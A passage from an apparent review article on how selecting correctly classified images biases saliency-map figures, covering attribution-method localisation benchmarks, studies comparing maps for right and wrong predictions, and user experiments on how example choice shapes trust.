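| RISE | 91.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 | 42.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 89.7 | 84.6 | 59.1 | 47.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 85.3 | 78.0 | 62.3 | 51.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 82.2 | 77.1 | 45.0 | 38.3 |
| SHAP | 81.9 | 76.9 | 42.6 | 36.4 |
| Gradient | 78.4 | 74.0 | 47.0 | 40.4 |
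| LIME | 78.0 | 67.1 | 45.5 | 35.1 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | 70.1 | 65.6 | 31.6 | 25.7 |

Every attribution method does better on images that both networks classify correctly, by 4 to 11 points in the pointing game and 6 to 14 in box overlap. A reader who saw only those images would overestimate how often the maps locate the object. But the order of the methods barely changes, so the selection rule makes little difference to someone who wants to know which method locates objects best. RISE and Extremal Perturbation swap first and second place in the pointing game, and LIME drops from fifth to seventh in box overlap.

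The other two scores, Insertion and Deletion, are less useful here. Insertion starts from a blank image, restores pixels in the order the map ranks them, and averages the network's confidence over the steps. Deletion removes pixels in the same order, and a low average counts as good. On random images, Grad-CAM's average Insertion score falls from 0.57 to 0.33, which looks worse, while its Deletion score falls from 0.07 to 0.04, which looks better. Nourelahi and colleagues show that both scores closely follow the network's confidence regardless of the map's quality, and confidence in the true class is lower when a set includes misclassified images.

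Nourelahi and colleagues' main conclusion about the networks also holds on random images. With gradient-based methods, adversarially trained networks produce maps that fall on the object more often than those of standard networks. For plain gradient maps, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 scores 21.7 points higher than the standard one in the pointing game on images that both classify correctly, and 17.1 points higher on random images. They describe the two sets of results as similar, except for the perturbation-based methods.

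The next table shows the ordinary network's score minus the adversarially trained network's score for RISE, which falls under that exception. A negative number means the adversarially trained network did better.

| Architecture | Pointing game, both correct | Pointing game, random | Box overlap, both correct | Box overlap, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | +1.0 | +17.6 | −4.4 | +9.8 |
| GoogLeNet | +0.5 | +6.5 | −18.2 | −4.4 |
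| ResNet-50 | +1.2 | +7.6 | −13.2 | −0.8 |
| MobileNet-v2 | +1.1 | +13.6 | −7.2 | +9.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | −0.1 | +5.2 | −15.4 | −9.0 |

In the pointing game, the two networks in each pair score almost the same on images that both classify correctly, but the ordinary network leads by 5 to 18 points on random images. This matches the invented example, where two models look identical in the figure but differ over the whole test set. In box overlap, the adversarially trained network leads in all five pairs on images that both classify correctly. On random images its lead shrinks in every pair, and for AlexNet and MobileNet the ordinary network leads by nearly 10 points. With 2,000 images, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 3 points, so these reversals are probably real.

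Random images understate the contrast, because many of them are images that both networks classify correctly. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that half of the random images are of this kind for the ResNet-50 pair. (The share over the whole validation set cannot exceed 56 percent, the accuracy of the weaker network.) In the pointing game with RISE, the ordinary network would then score 86 percent on the other half and the adversarially trained one 72 percent. The two networks would therefore differ by 14 points on the images that the rule discards, compared with about 1 point on those it keeps.

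The adversarially trained networks are 11 to 21 points less accurate, so accuracy probably explains part of this, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. AlexNet has a smaller accuracy gap than ResNet-50 (16.7 points against 19.9), but its gap in the pointing game on random images is more than twice as large as ResNet-50's.

Grad-CAM, the method most often used in figures, is less sensitive to how the images are chosen. On images that both networks classify correctly, pointing-game results range from a 3.8-point lead for the adversarially trained network to a 1.8-point lead for the ordinary one. On random images, the ordinary network leads in all five pairs, by 1.6 to 5.4 points. A figure of a dozen images could not show differences this small, however the images were selected.

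The test does not answer the question for every kind of figure. It compares networks in pairs, and a rule requiring all 12 networks to be right would select a smaller, easier set of images. It does not report results separately for images that every network got wrong, so it provides no evidence about figures that show them. It covers only convolutional networks. The scores also measure where a map falls on the image, not whether it looks scattered, sharp or convincing to a person.

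### Maps of right and wrong answers

Other studies compare the maps of a single model when it is right and when it is wrong.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, averaged saliency maps separately for correct and incorrect predictions. They used integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient as a blank image gradually turns into the real one. On an artificial dataset, the network had to classify images by whether they contained one cross or two. In the training images, the position of a small box in a bottom corner also gave away the answer, but in the test images that position was reversed. The average maps for correct and incorrect predictions differed obviously on this dataset. Viviano and colleagues saw no obvious difference on real chest X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart or pneumonia.

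This comparison is only a rough check. Viviano and colleagues judged the averages by eye, and two groups can have similar-looking averages even if the individual maps vary much more in one group. Averaging makes more sense for X-rays than for photographs because the heart and lungs are in roughly the same place in every X-ray. The number of images is unclear because the text gives 1,000 per dataset and the captions give 500.

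Their main experiments also suggest that correct answers and well-placed maps do not always occur together. They trained networks using methods meant to discourage reliance on anything outside a region marked by experts. One method raised a pneumonia classifier's score from 0.20 to 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, on test images in which a misleading pattern from training was reversed. But the overlap between the classifier's maps and the marked region fell from 0.05 to 0.02.

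*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) makes a stronger claim for HiT, a vision transformer that produces its own saliency maps. It reports that the maps fall on parts of the object whether or not the prediction is right. Its evidence is that, in a test on bird photographs, the map's centre of mass lay inside the bird's bounding box in 93.4 percent of images. That figure combines correct and incorrect predictions, so it cannot show that their maps are alike. If the network were wrong on 15 percent of images and all the misplaced maps belonged to those, 44 percent of its failures would have misplaced maps. The test is also lenient, since even a map spread evenly over the picture has its centre of mass in the middle, where the bird often is. Still, the claim is plausible for birds, because a network that mistakes one species for another has probably still used the bird.

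Two models' heatmaps can also differ in the same way whether the predictions are right or wrong. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) compares networks tuned on class labels with networks tuned on captions. In its example images, the caption-tuned networks' maps contain less background for both correct and incorrect predictions. According to the paper, this suggests that the difference does not merely reflect accuracy, and the visual differences are subtle but consistent with its measurements.

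Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) made the largest comparison, in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested both on X-rays from that hospital, a second American hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model marked findings such as fluid or an enlarged heart as present or absent in each X-ray, for a total of 303,768 decisions per model. When a finding was marked as present, the model was wrong between 47 and 66 percent of the time.

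Chapagai and colleagues measured how concentrated each map was on the chest. They divided the share of the map's contribution that fell inside the chest region by the share of the image that the region covers. They then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen correct flag had a more concentrated Grad-CAM map than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50 percent means no relation. For DenseNet-121, this chance was 48 percent at the training hospital, 49 percent at the second American hospital and 62 percent in Hanoi. For the transformer, it was between 52 and 54 percent at all three sites. In most of these settings, a figure showing only correct flags would therefore give a fair impression of how concentrated the maps of wrong flags are.

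For missed findings, the pattern was reversed. When DenseNet-121 failed to flag a finding that was present, its map was usually more concentrated than when it correctly left a finding unflagged, with a probability between 65 and 78 percent depending on the hospital. Chapagai and colleagues explain these as near misses, in which the network found strong evidence that fell just short of its threshold. Leaving out these failures would make the maps look less concentrated than they are, so selecting images by correctness does not always make a model look better.

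The chest region is large and easy to hit, and a finer measure shows much larger effects. For 827 findings at the second American hospital, radiologists had outlined the affected area. The brightest point of DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 54.1 percent of all these findings, and for 68.7 percent of those the network had flagged. For the transformer, the figures were 36.8 percent and 15.1 percent. Looking only at each model's correct detections would therefore overestimate DenseNet-121's rate by about 15 points, underestimate the transformer's by about 22, and make the gap between them appear to be 54 points instead of 17. The two models flagged different findings, so this comparison does not test the effect of choosing images that both classify correctly, which would give both the same images. According to Chapagai and colleagues, Grad-CAM also explained the transformer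 poorly, and it agreed only weakly with two other methods.

These gaps do not show that correctness itself changes the maps, because the groups may contain different kinds of image. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), a study of breast scans, warns that such differences in case mix can affect localisation scores on their own. For example, maps are more likely to hit large objects by chance, and the study scores its maps against chance. Case mix also accounted for much of the apparent relation in the Hanoi chest X-rays. When Chapagai and colleagues pooled all the findings, a correct flag had a 62 percent chance of having the more concentrated map, but within individual findings the typical chance was only 53 percent.

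The size of the selection bias in a figure does not depend on its cause. If the all-correct images contain more large, isolated objects, their maps will give too favourable an impression of the whole test set, whatever the reason. But a researcher who wants to explain the difference needs to know the cause, because a network that handles small objects poorly needs a different remedy from one that relies on the background.

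## Does the choice of examples change what viewers conclude?

A selection rule can change the heatmaps in a figure without changing what anyone concludes from it. Nourelahi and colleagues found the largest average difference in localisation in RISE's box-overlap score. With that difference, a figure of twelve images would average about 6.8 successful maps if both networks had classified every image correctly, and 5.1 if the images were random. But the count in a random figure typically varies by about 1.7 through chance alone, so a reader of a single figure could hardly tell the bias from luck. Looking at many figures would average out the chance variation but would not remove a bias that they all share.

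A direct test would show three groups of readers heatmaps from the same models and compare their conclusions. One group would see only images the models classified correctly, another a random sample, and the third only images the models got wrong. Nobody seems to have run this test. The available experiments varied the kind of image, whether the model classified it correctly, or the accompanying explanation. An experiment that varies only the explanation shows how heatmaps influence people, but not how the choice of images does.

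### Clear and ambiguous images

Leemann, Rong and colleagues (2023), in *Caution to the Exemplars*, come closest to varying the selection rule. They note that people auditing a model usually have time for only a few examples, and they tested whether the kind of example affects trust. Their 320 participants saw a model's explanations for examples from an image dataset and a tabular dataset. Human raters had disagreed about the correct label for some examples (the ambiguous ones) but not for others.

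The ambiguity of the examples could substantially affect trust, depending on the type of data and the quality of the explanation. Unambiguous examples raised trust when the explanations were plausible. When the explanations were highly implausible, unambiguous examples helped participants notice this, and trust fell.

A likely reason is that people can check an explanation more easily when they know the right answer. If a photograph clearly shows a pizza, viewers know the correct label and roughly where the evidence is, so a heatmap on the pizza is reassuring and one on the tablecloth is alarming. If the photograph could show either a pizza or a flatbread, they cannot tell whether the prediction is right or which details should decide it, so a good heatmap reassures them less and a bad one is harder to spot.

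Showing only clear images can make sensible maps more convincing, but it can also reveal maps that make no sense, so it does not always make a model look better.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps, including this one, which used pictures of food. It covers what people did with the maps, such as accepting or rejecting a prediction, rather than how much they said they trusted the model. For these behaviors too, the ambiguity of the images mattered more than the quality of the maps.

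This result applies only loosely to all-correct images, because models can agree on how to label an image when people don't. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compares agreement among models with agreement among people on CIFAR-10H, which adds labels from many people to CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images.

| | Models agree | Models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| People agree | 3,310 | 255 |
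| People disagree | 5,044 | 1,391 |

People agree on 36 percent of all these images and on 40 percent of those on which the models agree. Keeping only the images on which the models agree would therefore increase the share of clear images only slightly. In a set of 3,572 photographs of facial expressions, the shares are 28 and 41 percent. The models agree but people do not on 1,195 of these photographs, and the models classified 1,092 of those correctly. People can therefore find an image ambiguous even when every model classifies it correctly.

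The link may be closer than these counts suggest. People disagree about nearly two-thirds of the CIFAR-10H images, so the study probably counts even slight dissent as disagreement, and many of those images may be only slightly ambiguous. On ImageNet, observers in Meding and colleagues' study could usually tell an image that every model classified correctly from one that every model got wrong.

### Two introductory examples and fifteen cases

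In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of examples on 418 people in the United Kingdom, after registering their hypotheses and methods. Participants judged a program that classifies skin lesions. For each lesion, they saw a photograph, a melanoma score, a reliability score that indicated how familiar this kind of image was to the program, and a saliency map with an expert's outline of the lesion. They rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, each from 0 to 100.

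Before the task, one group saw no example predictions, a second saw two confident predictions, a third saw two unconfident predictions, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the program's output. Everyone then judged 15 cases from one of five packages.

Average trust was about 70 after two confident examples and 71 after two unconfident ones. The difference is not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with anything from confident examples lowering trust by about 6 points to raising it by about 3. The only significant difference in trust was between people who saw no examples (67) and those who saw the demonstration of the program's weaknesses (73).

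The "positive" and "negative" examples in Ventura and colleagues' study differed in the program's confidence, not in whether it was right, so the result doesn't show that successes and failures make the same impression. Two examples were also a small part of what participants saw, because before starting they could practise by switching between other predictions, and they did so a median of 13 times.

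The package of cases had a clearer effect, explaining 6.4 percent of the variance in trust. Average trust varied between packages with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, compared with 12.2 points among people who saw the same package. Two packages would typically differ by four or five points. This may understate the effect of selection, because Ventura and colleagues included at least one correctly identified melanoma, one correctly identified harmless mole, one false alarm and one missed melanoma in every package. No package therefore resembled a figure showing only successes or only failures.

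Participants never learned which predictions were correct, so they must have responded to the photographs, scores and maps. The experiment cannot separate their effects. Readers of a heatmap figure, however, usually know the true label.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases mattered considerably more than the introduction, but the gap was large only for calibration, meaning how far a participant's trust lay from the program's actual performance. The package explained an average of 30.6 percent of the variance in calibration, and the introduction added 3.2 percent. The gap was small for trust itself, where the introduction explained a further 5.4 percent of the variance.

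Much of the 30.6 percent follows from how the study defines calibration. Let $T$ be a participant's average trust and $B$ the benchmark that the researchers compared it with, such as the program's accuracy on the 15 cases in that package. Calibration depends on the gap $T-B$. Even if everyone trusted the program equally, the gap would differ between packages because $B$ does. If the small differences in trust between packages are unrelated to the benchmark, the share of variance that the package explains is

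$$\frac{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_B^2+\sigma_e^2},$$

where $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of average trust between packages (3.2 points), $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation among people who saw the same package (12.2 points), and $\sigma_B$ is the standard deviation of the benchmark. Suppose $\sigma_B$ is 7.5 points, which is plausible because one case in 15 is worth 6.7 points of accuracy. The formula then gives 31 percent. The table applies the same assumption to all three of the study's measures.

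| Measure | Variance explained by package | Calibration variance explained by package | Prediction from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in each prediction | 6.4% | 30.6% | 31% |
| Estimated accuracy | 6.8% | 33.1% | 34% |
| General trust questionnaire after the task | 0.2% | 12.4% | 16% |

This is a rough check, since the reported figures average over six benchmarks, some of which are the same for every package. But trust scores on the questionnaire hardly differed between packages, so almost all of the 12.4 percent must come from the benchmarks.

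Ventura and colleagues interpret the larger calibration figures as a sign that participants noticed differences in the program's performance. But if participants' trust had followed those differences perfectly, the gap between trust and performance would have been the same in every package, and the package would have explained none of the variance in calibration. A high figure therefore suggests, if anything, that trust did not follow performance closely. The 6.4 percent figure is better evidence of how much the choice of cases changed people's judgements.

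### Ten photographs of wolves and huskies

The LIME paper's test with wolves and huskies shows how a few well-chosen mistakes can reveal a flaw in a classifier. The researchers deliberately trained a bad one on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

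In "Why Should I Trust You?", which introduced LIME, graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course saw ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky on snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then answered the same questions after seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations.

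| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The photographs and predictions stayed the same, so the change came from the explanations or from a second look. No group looked twice without explanations, so the test can't separate these two causes. It also can't show what would have happened with different photographs.

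But the choice of photographs probably helped the students. In the eight photographs classified correctly, every wolf had snow and no husky did, so students could not tell from those predictions whether the classifier used the animal or the background. Only the two mistakes distinguish these possibilities. Before seeing any explanation, 12 students suspected the snow, though all of them also suggested other patterns.

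*Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020) argues that, without explanations, people need to see many correct and incorrect classifications to discover a shortcut of this kind. But almost half of these students suspected one after seeing only two mistakes, probably because both suggested that the snow mattered. Two mistakes caused by blurred photographs would have been much less informative.

Heatmaps can partly make up for an uninformative choice of images. Explanations that highlighted the snow would probably have alerted many of the students even if they had seen only the correct predictions. A figure with only correct predictions is less informative if its maps highlight the animal and the background together, because readers then have no clear map or misclassified image to show them that the model relies on the background.

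### Correct and incorrect predictions

In a small study with twenty participants, *Minimalistic Explanations* (2019) found that people trust an explanation less when it supports a wrong label. The explanations were small patches of an image. Participants gave an average trust rating of 3.89 to patches that explained the correct label and 2.17 to those that explained a wrong label. They recognised the object from 76 percent of the patches for correct labels but only 19 percent of those for wrong labels.

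This suggests that a figure of misclassified images would make a worse impression than one of correctly classified images, even if the maps were equally accurate. A patch that supports a wrong label looks odd because the prediction is wrong, but it may accurately show what the network used.

Other studies tested whether maps help people perform a task, and the result often depended on whether the model was right. Müller found that maps helped people judge the model, for example by predicting its answers, mostly when it was wrong. Maps helped people classify the images themselves only when the model was right. Two research groups could therefore test the same maps on the same task and reach opposite conclusions because one used more misclassified images.

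Müller describes a study by Sayres and colleagues that shows how this could happen in medicine. Saliency maps made doctors more accurate when patients had diabetic eye disease, but less accurate when they did not. Suppose the maps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on diseased eyes and lowered it by 10 on healthy ones. A test with equal numbers of each would find no effect, while one with 80 percent diseased eyes would find a benefit of 6 points. Both results would be correct for their samples, but the maps would lower overall accuracy in a clinic where most patients are healthy.

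The difficulty of the images matters too. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, which pointed out the spider labelled "spider web", also tested whether maps help people judge a classifier's labels. According to Müller, the maps did not help with everyday objects or, overall, with dog breeds, and they made people less accurate on dog photographs altered to fool the classifier. Müller suggests that the maps led participants who did not know the breeds to agree with wrong predictions.

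The effect of saliency maps depends on the kind of mistake the network made. Shen and Huang had participants guess which wrong label a network had given to an image. Müller reports that maps made their guesses worse when the network had confused similar-looking objects or relied on a related background, but made no difference when the image's own label was wrong or the network had picked out another object in the scene. Misclassified images include all these kinds of mistake, so a dozen of them could give very different impressions depending on the mix.

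*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* reports a larger experiment on mushroom picking, in which the effects of explanations also varied from one mushroom to another. The 501 participants made decisions about mushrooms with help from a classifier, and different groups saw Grad-CAM maps, similar images, or concepts that the network had detected. Similar images generally improved decisions the most. Explanations seemed particularly effective when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification. A test with few such cases might find little benefit from any of the explanations.

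*Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that an explanation's usefulness depended on how much correct information it contained and on whether that matched the correctness of the model's advice. Text explanations made participants rely too much on the model, and adding saliency maps reduced this.

Some studies depend less on image selection. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) asked participants to identify the features a network used and to predict whether it would classify an image correctly. Müller reports that saliency maps helped with both tasks, although participants still did not understand how the features affected the network's answers.

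None of these studies compared selection rules, so none can show how its own rule affected what viewers concluded. *NBDT* (2020), which proposes a classifier built around a decision tree, asked people whether they would rather trust an expert who explained a prediction with a Grad-CAM map or one who used a path through the tree. People preferred the tree, but the survey included only images on which both models gave the same prediction. It is unknown whether they would still prefer it when the models disagree. It is also unknown whether the CBAM user study's result would hold for other images, because that study used only images that both networks had classified correctly.

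### Experts who stop after a few maps

Limited evidence suggests that experts, like the public, may generalise from a few pictures. Müller describes interviews in which Balayn and colleagues (2022) asked professional developers how they use saliency maps to find faults in image classifiers. The developers found the maps useful, especially for incorrect predictions. But once a few examples seemed to show a problem, they tended to stop looking for others.

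Stopping early does little harm if the developer wants one suspicion to test, but it is more serious if they want to know how the network generally works, because a different fault may be more common. In another study in the review, Sun and colleagues found that developers who had spotted a problem were often unsure whether it affected the whole dataset.

The choice of images also matters more when viewers stop early. Someone who stops at the first revealing map in a figure of twelve may base nearly their whole conclusion on one unusual example, instead of weighing it equally with the other eleven.

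Balayn and colleagues also found that people wrongly assume that features highlighted in correctly classified images are relevant and that features highlighted in misclassified images are not. Choosing images by correctness could therefore mislead viewers even when it doesn't change the heatmaps. Suppose a network's heatmaps for "school bus" highlight the road equally often whether the network is right or wrong. Readers shown only correctly classified images might conclude that roads help the network recognise buses, while readers shown its failures might dismiss the same highlighting as part of the mistake.

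In the earlier notation, $p_1$ and $p_0$ would be equal, so the images would have no selection bias for this feature. The readers would still reach different conclusions, because they know which predictions were correct and interpret the maps accordingly. Nobody has tested this prediction with matched sets of heatmaps, but the test would be easy to run.

### When the choice matters

The conflicting results make more sense if the effect of an example depends on what it lets a viewer check. In an unambiguous photograph, a viewer can see when a map highlights the wrong place. When a classifier calls a husky on snow a wolf, a viewer can see whether the highlighted region is the animal or its background. In both cases, different images could hide the problem.

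The two introductory examples in the skin lesion study gave participants little basis for judging the program, whether the predictions shown were confident or unconfident. Most participants could not tell a melanoma from a harmless mole by eye, and nobody told them whether the predictions in the task were right. They also saw many more examples afterwards. By contrast, a researcher reading a paper on ImageNet classifiers is familiar with most of the objects and can usually find the true label in the caption, and the figure may contain the only maps they ever see from that network.

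Whether the examples are adequate also depends on the conclusion they are meant to support. Two revealing mistakes, like images that an algorithm selects for variety, can show that a shortcut exists but not how often the network uses it. The experiments mostly concerned trust or individual predictions, so they provide little evidence on whether readers correct for the selection rule when the caption states it.

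### Trust and a researcher's conclusions

Most of these experiments measured laypeople's trust. Researchers want to know what a network uses, how often it does so, and how it differs from another network, and trust can be a poor guide to any of these. In the husky test, trust fell because the students had learned something true about the classifier. Viewers in another test might give the same rating because a correct but unfamiliar map looks strange.

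How much people's answers shift can also depend on the question. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) studied a classifier that learns from a user's feedback. The share of participants who believed it had learned the correct rule was 35 percent without explanations and 65 percent with explanations that came to match the rule. The share who believed its predictions were correct rose less, from 65 to 77 percent. The explanations apparently changed people's view of how the classifier worked more than their view of its accuracy, a difference that a single trust rating could not show.

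Asking about such beliefs separately may not be enough to distinguish them. In the skin lesion study, ratings of trust, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy were strongly correlated, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. Ventura and colleagues suggest that participants could not reliably tell the three apart without more guidance.

Higher trust also doesn't mean that people make better decisions. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites earlier research in which people's ratings of explanations did not predict how well they performed. It also warns that people tend to overestimate how well they understand a device or process. Researchers can instead record a person's own decision before revealing the model's, then count how often the person switches. This measures willingness to follow the model, but not what the person believes about its reasoning.

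It is also unclear how far results from laypeople apply to researchers. In Müller's review, at least 62 percent of the studies used laypeople, and only four (6 percent) used AI experts. Researchers know more about shortcuts and sampling, and they can run further tests. But more than a third of the students in the husky test initially trusted a classifier designed to fail.

A better experiment would ask questions with known answers. For example, readers could estimate, for each of two networks, how many of 100 random test images have a heatmap that falls on the object. Researchers would randomly assign each reader to see a figure with only correctly classified images, a random sample or a stratified sample, then compare the estimates with the true numbers. They would also give half of each group a caption stating how the images were selected, to test whether disclosure is enough to correct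 the bias.
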